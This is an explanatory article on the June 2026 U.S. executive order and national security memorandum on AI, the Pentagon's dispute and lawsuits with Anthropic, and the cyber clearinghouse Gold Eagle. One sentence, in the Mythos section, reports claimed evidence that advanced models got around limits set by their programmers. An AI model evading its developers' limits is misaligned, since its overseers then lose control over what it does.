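# The White House AI directives of June 2026: Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

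## What the two directives are and what legal force they have

Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) are two directives on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. The order is mainly about computer security. In it Trump told federal agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a voluntary arrangement through which AI developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The memorandum is about the government's own use of AI. In it he told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and he set terms for the companies that supply it.

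The order is dated June 2. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long. Trump assigned the work task by task rather than addressing the order to a list of officials. The Secretary of the Treasury, for example, must form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate their search for software flaws, and the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. For AI companies, the most important part concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it before its general release.

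NSPM-11, "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise", followed on June 5. The "national security enterprise" covers the Defense Department (the Pentagon), the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. It uses the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, "Secretary of War". The policy is organized under four "pillars". Adoption requires agencies to get advanced models to their staff without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers. Assurance requires that systems be reliable and controllable, and that no supplier be able to switch them off. Accountability prohibits censorship, "ideological bias" and unlawful surveillance, and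 keeps commanders answerable. The memorandum also orders a new version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as a replacement for a Biden-era one that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

The two directives were signed three days apart. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Adam Lackey, an executive at the military software company Onebrief, wrote that they came "in the span of two weeks", though the next sentences give the correct dates. Lackey also described the June 2 order as "mandating rapid AI adoption", which fits the memorandum better, because the tools the order asks agencies to adopt are mostly for defensive security. A third directive, NSPM-12, did come within two weeks of the first. It covers the cybersecurity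 of sensitive military and intelligence networks, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates it to June 12.

### Instructions to officials

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, normally to officials of the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, traced the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Few people now dispute that the power exists, and disputes are usually about whether a given order rests on a valid source of authority, either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has delegated.

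National security memoranda have a shorter history, dating from the National Security Act of 1947. *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024), a study of how presidents use the National Security Council, describes them as notices that tell department heads what the president has decided and usually require them to act on it. Some deal with non-military matters. Ronald Reagan used one in 1986 to help the domestic machine tool industry, and Joe Biden used one in 2022 against fishing vessels suspected of forced labour. Biden's was also numbered 11, but it is unrelated to Trump's NSPM-11. The name changes with the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda. Many remain secret for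 decades, but NSPM-11 is public, apart from a classified annex that was to follow.

The choice between an executive order and a memorandum makes very little legal difference. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that a directive's legal force depends on the substance of the president's decision, whatever the document is called, and cited a letter from Franklin Roosevelt that government lawyers had treated as having the force of law. This is the executive branch's view of its own powers, though Richards reported it without dissent. The practical difference is in publication. Executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, unless they affect only federal agencies and staff, while a memorandum appears there only if the president determines that it has general applicability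 and legal effect.

Both directives bind officials, but scholars disagree about how far a president may direct an official when a statute assigns the task to that official. Galvin set out three positions. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution places all executive power in the president, who may therefore direct every administrative act. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued that when Congress gives a power to the head of an executive agency, it normally implies that the president may direct its use. The law professor Kevin Stack would allow such direction only where the statute names the president. Galvin concluded that national security directives are permissible under all three, though Stack's position leaves the president less room. The dispute hardly arises for the parts of the June 2 order that deal with civilian networks, because the U.S. Code already makes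 the Secretary of Homeland Security's powers over information security "subject to direction by the President".

Both directives stay in force until Trump or a later president changes them, which takes only a signature. Richards traced one rule, on notices telling contractors' employees that they need not join a union, through four presidents. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump has already reversed AI directives in this way. He rescinded Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, and NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* noted.

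Congress can pass a law canceling a directive that rests on power it delegated to the president, refuse to fund the directive, or write its terms into statute so that no later president can drop them alone. It rarely cancels one because the president can veto the attempt. One study that Richards cited found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress cannot override a directive that rests on powers the Constitution gives only to the president, and this limit may protect some of the orders a president gives the armed forces as commander in chief.

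### Companies and money

Private companies are outside this chain of command, so a president needs a power from the Constitution or Congress to impose a duty on them. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. Congress can grant the power in advance. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets presidents require firms to put national defence contracts first, and Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

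Trump named no specific statute as the basis for either directive. Both open by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general terms, whereas the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, issued a week later, cites particular sections of the U.S. Code. The scheme for early access to models is therefore voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

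That clause only stops officials from reading a licensing power into Section 3. They keep the powers they hold under other laws, which Section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The difference was visible within weeks in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July 9 Congressional Research Service explanation of the order for members of Congress. It discusses the voluntary framework alongside the administration's separate demand that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

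NSPM-11 affects companies through government contracts. The government may decide what it buys and on what terms, and the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", with firms that repeatedly act against its policy. A firm that refuses the terms breaks no law, but it loses the government as a customer, possibly a very large one.

A president also cannot create funding by directive. The Constitution leaves spending to Congress, and Richards cited a case in which a federal appeals court relied on that principle in ruling against Trump's attempt to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities. Both June directives require agencies to carry them out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency with a new task therefore has to use funds it already has, move money where the law allows, or ask Congress for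 more.

The wording is routine. A Biden cybersecurity order reprinted in the U.S. Code has almost the same sentence, so its use in June is no sign that the White House foresaw a funding shortage. NSPM-11, however, repeats the condition twice, first in the passage on secure computing facilities and an AI test range, and again in the one on research into reliable and controllable systems. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for the order's clearinghouse, for which the Treasury had made no specific request in its 2027 budget, or for its wider cybersecurity services to states and local authorities. Lackey makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon's AI software.

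Both documents also close with a clause under which they create no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. A hospital could not sue under the order for the cybersecurity help it mentions, and a software company could not use the memorandum to claim a contract. According to Richards, people can still go to court to challenge what an agency does to implement a president's order if the action conflicts with a statute. The legal basis for the challenge must come from that statute or another source outside the directive.

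### The agencies and the systems they protect

Five bodies do much of the work under the two directives:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon and of the intelligence community, describes its mission as leading the government in cryptology, which takes in both electronic eavesdropping and cybersecurity. Its director decides which AI models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
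- The Committee on National Security Systems brings agencies together to oversee the security of the government's most sensitive networks. Under NSPM-12 a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, lists the Pentagon, the NSA and the budget office among those with seats.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the president's budget office. It also oversees information security policy across the civilian agencies.
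- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has authority over the security of their most important systems.

The term "national security system" separates the scope of the two directives. The U.S. Code defines it as an information system, run by an agency or on its behalf, that meets one of two tests. The first covers systems whose function involves intelligence, codes and ciphers for national security, command of military forces, or equipment built into a weapon, as well as systems otherwise directly critical to a military or intelligence mission. The second covers systems that the government protects at all times under the procedures for classified information. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not become a national security system merely because a mission depends on it.

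The authority of OMB and Homeland Security mostly does not extend to these systems. The statute also gives the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence OMB's main policy powers over a second group: other Pentagon and intelligence systems whose compromise would cripple the agency's mission. OMB and Homeland Security oversee ordinary civilian systems, and Homeland Security can issue "binding operational directives", which are compulsory security instructions to other agencies. This is why the June 2 order gives separate cyber defence tasks to the Committee on National Security Systems, the Pentagon and CISA.

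### Deadlines

Trump set deadlines of 30 and 60 days in the order and 90 and 120 days in the memorandum. The deadlines, counted from each document's signing date, fall on these dates in 2026.

| Due | Product | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 (order) | Action to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems |
| July 2 | The same for the Pentagon's information systems | Secretary of Defense |
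| July 2 | Binding operational directives and guidance for civilian systems | Homeland Security, through CISA |
| July 2 | AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury |
| July 2 | Decision on whether existing grant money can support AI tools that find software flaws | OMB |
| August 1 (order) | Classified tests and threshold for covered frontier models | Treasury, NSA, CISA |
| August 1 | Voluntary framework for early access to those models | Treasury, NSA, CISA |
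| August 1 | Wider hiring routes for federal cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management |
| September 3 (memorandum) | Update of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | Secretary of Defense |
| September 3 | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, OMB |
| September 3 | Classified annex | None named |
| September 3 | Roadmap for access to advanced computing | White House science adviser, OMB |
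| October 3 (memorandum) | Revised procurement processes for buying AI models from several vendors | Pentagon, intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology | Pentagon, Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| October 3 | First steps towards shared exchanges of AI data and models | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon, Energy, NSA |
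| October 3 | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| October 3 | AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon |
| October 3 | Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon, NSA |
| October 3 | Standard methods for testing AI systems | Pentagon, through NSA; Director of National Intelligence |

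Several tasks have no deadline, including the Attorney General's work on AI-assisted computer crime and the collection of intelligence on foreign AI. Each year, the Secretary of Defense must review Directive 3000.09, and agency heads must review the other guidance they revise under the memorandum. Neither document sets a penalty for missing a deadline.

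## From deregulation to the June directives, January 2025 to May 2026

Trump returned to office opposed to regulating AI, and at first he mostly removed rules. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main AI order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He needed a second order because agencies had spent over a year carrying out Biden's, and revoking it did not cancel the policies they had issued.

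In the new order, Trump told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They were to identify anything that might obstruct his own policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it.

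Klare (2026) described this in the Arms Control Today article *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. The text is narrower, since officials could keep anything that did not conflict with the new policy. It also did not mention NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 later rescinded.

The order also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. Michele Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reported that the plan contained more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its main promise to AI companies was light regulation. In passages that Klare quoted, the White House described a race for "global dominance" and called on the country to "dismantle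 unnecessary regulatory barriers" holding back private firms.

Besides deregulation, the plan covered cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI models and assessments of their national security risks, according to the entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The administration therefore already accepted in 2025 that the government should examine powerful models, but it had not yet arranged to see them before their release.

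### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same thinking to the military on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He cited Executive Order 14179 and the action plan, and told senior leaders and commanders to create an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Staff were to rebuild their work as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed then, rather than just add AI to existing routines. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed.

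Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to lead the way:

- Swarm Forge, in which elite military units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulation.
- Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
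- Project Grant, on deterrence, which Hegseth described only in general terms.
- GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents, for AI agents that do administrative work.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. The armed services, combatant commands and defence agencies each had 30 days to name at least three projects of their own to follow soon after. Hegseth expected to fund the immediate effort partly from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law.

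Hegseth's most demanding target was to get new commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models that were "months or years old", and ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange the faster delivery with suppliers. He made the ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion for choosing a supplier. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Offices that refuse to share data must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

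In the most consequential passage, near the end, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI developers usually attach a usage policy to their models that lists prohibited uses. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit how the military uses a model.

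In *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, an article for The Nation, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) predicted that this haste would produce flawed weapons, high prices and less accountability. They also objected that Hegseth gave no real guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict. The unclassified text supports this objection, because it mentions lawfulness only in the passage about suppliers' terms. But they went too far in writing that the Pentagon was trying to eliminate "virtually all" of the normal controls on a new technology. The new board cannot waive statutes, and Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, remained in force, although Hegseth ordered a review to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

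### The dispute with Anthropic

One supplier, Anthropic, had already refused to accept such a clause. Its Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government authorised for classified networks, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, published by Breaking Defense. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts.

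Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic had been good. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

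In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December 4 to March 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate lethal autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to weapons could lapse as models improved, but the one to surveillance was harder to negotiate away because Anthropic did not accept lawfulness as a sufficient standard.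 Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide what the armed forces could do. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. In public he argued that only the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", may determine what the armed forces do. Michael had a more practical worry, that an operation could depend on a company's answer. He stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of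 the limits.

Hegseth ended the February meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

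Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Several agencies blocked Claude that day.

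The formal designation is dated March 3. It is based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

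The record in Lin's court undercut much of this. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Accounts of the complaint about operations also differ. In Freedberg's account, Anthropic raised questions about reports that the military had planned attacks on Venezuela and Iran with Claude's help. On this point, the court record contains only a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

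Michael also kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive Pentagon systems when there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute, together with the two social media orders, before Lin in California. It challenged the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

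In March, Lin granted Anthropic a temporary order, which *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces in full. On August 27, she gave judgment for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the 2010 statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She said the Pentagon could still choose a different AI supplier.

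The D.C. Circuit sided with the government on April 8, 2026, when Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes the order. The United States was then at war with Iran. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI in wartime.

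On September 25 the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the restrictions on Claude and the contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt the model's reliability in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

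Her dissent identifies the real disagreement between the two courts. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its product and found none. The majority in Washington accepted a lesser danger as sufficient, that a supplier with openly stated limits might prove unreliable when the military needed it. On that reading, the government could use the 2018 law against any company that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes. In its October 13 request for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic similarly warned that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

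Both results stand for now because they concern different statutes. Lin's judgment against the government was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, ABC News reported, but the designation under the 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from the procurements it covers. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using the company's products. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it probably would, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

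The quarrel led fairly directly to the June 5 memorandum and its clause on ending contracts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came from the dispute. He thought the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits but said it could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, linked a series of Senate proposals on military AI to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, starting with Hegseth's January demand for "any lawful use".

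### Mythos and the turn to cybersecurity

The June 2 order has a different origin. On April 7, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos, and Project Glasswing, a programme for using it in cyber defence. The company said it did not plan to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting hidden software flaws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). It shared Mythos with other technology companies and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could check their own defences.

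Someone who finds a software flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so it matters who gets a capable model first. If hospitals, banks and software makers get it a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix some of their flaws before criminals or foreign governments find them. This is the reasoning behind the early access and the "trusted partners" in the June 2 order.

A single company's restraint could not provide that protection for long. Klare wrote that AI experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would before long. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, warned in Foreign Affairs that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". In a late April memo quoted by the Washington Examiner, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that entities based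 mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

Mythos also put the administration in the awkward position of wanting help from a company it had declared a security risk. Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to Mythos. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials, and Trump said shortly afterwards that a deal with the company was "possible". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from about the same time that OMB was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

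Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", in which the government had to harden its networks against a model with unusual abilities to find and patch flaws. That is a fair reason to study the model and to want software companies to have it, but it does not explain why the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would run software from a supplier that the Pentagon said it could not trust.

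Klare also attributed the change in policy to evidence that advanced models had got around limits set by their programmers. That evidence may have influenced opinion in Washington, but it had little effect on the order's main test, which concerns a model's cyber capabilities and not whether it obeys its developers.

### Agreements with eight companies

The Pentagon meanwhile found replacements for Claude. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their services on classified networks: SpaceX (which owns the developer of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the AI startup Reflection. The Pentagon said all eight had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology. The wording differs slightly from the "any lawful use" of Hegseth's January memorandum but follows the same principle. The announcement came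 more than two months before his deadline for changing the contracts.

Michael explained the number of suppliers by saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Until then, Claude had been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner. During the war with Iran, the military had combined it with the Maven Smart System, a data analysis system built by the software company Palantir, to sift intelligence and suggest hundreds of targets. Anthropic's refusal in February therefore threatened a system in wartime use. With eight suppliers, a refusal by any one of them would disrupt the Pentagon's work much less.

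Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements and called military access to such systems "long overdue". When questioned in the Senate the day before the announcement, Hegseth had told Senator Jacky Rosen that "AI is not making lethal decisions" and that humans make them. His assurance described current practice, whereas Anthropic had wanted a contractual limit.

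### The order Trump shelved in May

By late May the White House had an executive order on AI security ready to sign and had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but Trump called off the signing at short notice. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press), attributed the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

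The objectors had some reason to worry about where the policy was heading. Before the draft appeared, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The draft was far less strict, with the same voluntary access and clause against mandatory licences as the final order.

Trump signed a text nearly identical to the May draft on June 2. It kept the opening's praise for American industry and refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", along with the cybersecurity clearinghouse and the tests of models' abilities. Lennett singled out the change in how long developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, while the signed order allows up to 30.

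The shorter period spares participating companies up to two months of possible delay, which matters when rival developers release new models every few months. It also leaves officials a third of the time to examine a model and prepare for its effects. Critics still disagreed about whether the scheme was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", because it is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would remain voluntary in practice. He warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI, possibly including what content their models may produce.

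## How the June 2 order defends networks and gives officials early sight of models

Executive Order 14409 has five sections, and two of them contain nearly all the tasks it assigns. Section 2 covers defending computer networks, and Section 3 covers testing powerful AI models and sharing them early. Section 1 gives the policy behind both, which is to harden government and private systems, protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and cultivate advanced AI. The order does little to pursue the intellectual property aim. Section 4 covers prosecuting hackers, but no official is given a task aimed at foreign companies that copy American models. Trump took up the protection of AI technology three days later in NSPM-11.

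### Deadlines for repairing government systems

In the first two tasks of Section 2, Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of Defense 30 days each to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the systems they oversee by "taking appropriate and expeditious action". He named no specific action, so almost any step would satisfy the wording.

Section 2(c) required Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding operational directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of federal civilian systems. The guidance also had to expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help agencies, states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get such tools.

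CISA moved quickly on the federal systems. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference in Baltimore on June 4 that a directive carrying out the order would appear that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, eight days after the order and three weeks before the deadline. The agency had probably started drafting it before Trump signed the order, because eight days is very little time to write compulsory rules for the whole civilian government, and its notice presents the directive as an update of two older ones without mentioning the order.

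Under the directive, an agency sorts software flaws by four tests:

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of "known exploited vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that hackers have already used;
- whether an attacker could automate the attack;
- how much control a successful attacker would gain.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that is exposed, exploited and automatable and would give an attacker full control, Executive Gov reported. Repairs to lower-risk flaws can wait. In some cases staff must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch. CISA gave AI as one reason for the new timetable. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI may help them exploit it faster.

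Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory from the same date. Agencies may not be able to keep to the timetable. Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, pointed out that the catalogue already held more than 1,600 flaws with mandatory deadlines, and that agencies were missing them.

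### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

CISA's directive binds only federal civilian agencies. But CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and infrastructure operators to follow the same steps, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists.

The order promises these organisations easier access to security tools. Trump named "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples. They often depend on the same software as much larger organisations but have far fewer people to look after it. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so a model that the NSA has judged unusually good at hacking might also help a small water company find weaknesses in its own systems. But the order only tells officials to "facilitate access". It does not say who should supply the tools or at what price, and it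 provides no new funds.

The order also directed OMB to check whether any existing grant programme had money to spare for applicants developing AI that detects software flaws. It directed the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, to expand the ways the United States Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technology specialists, brings in cybersecurity staff and places them in agencies.

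Section 2 offers little support for Lackey's phrase "mandating rapid AI adoption", because none of its tasks requires an agency to adopt an AI system. Trump did credit his administration in the preamble with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry".

### The clearinghouse called Gold Eagle

The most ambitious part of Section 2 is the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Secretary of the Treasury had to form it within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its jobs are to keep different groups from scanning the same software, to find and confirm flaws, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

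The need for this was clear by the spring, because capable models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them. The burden was heaviest for maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often look after. Much commercial software contains open-source code without any record of it. After hackers attacked Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and repair the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

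The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with CISA and the Pentagon, using what the White House called "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". Officials said it was already receiving and prioritising reports of flaws.

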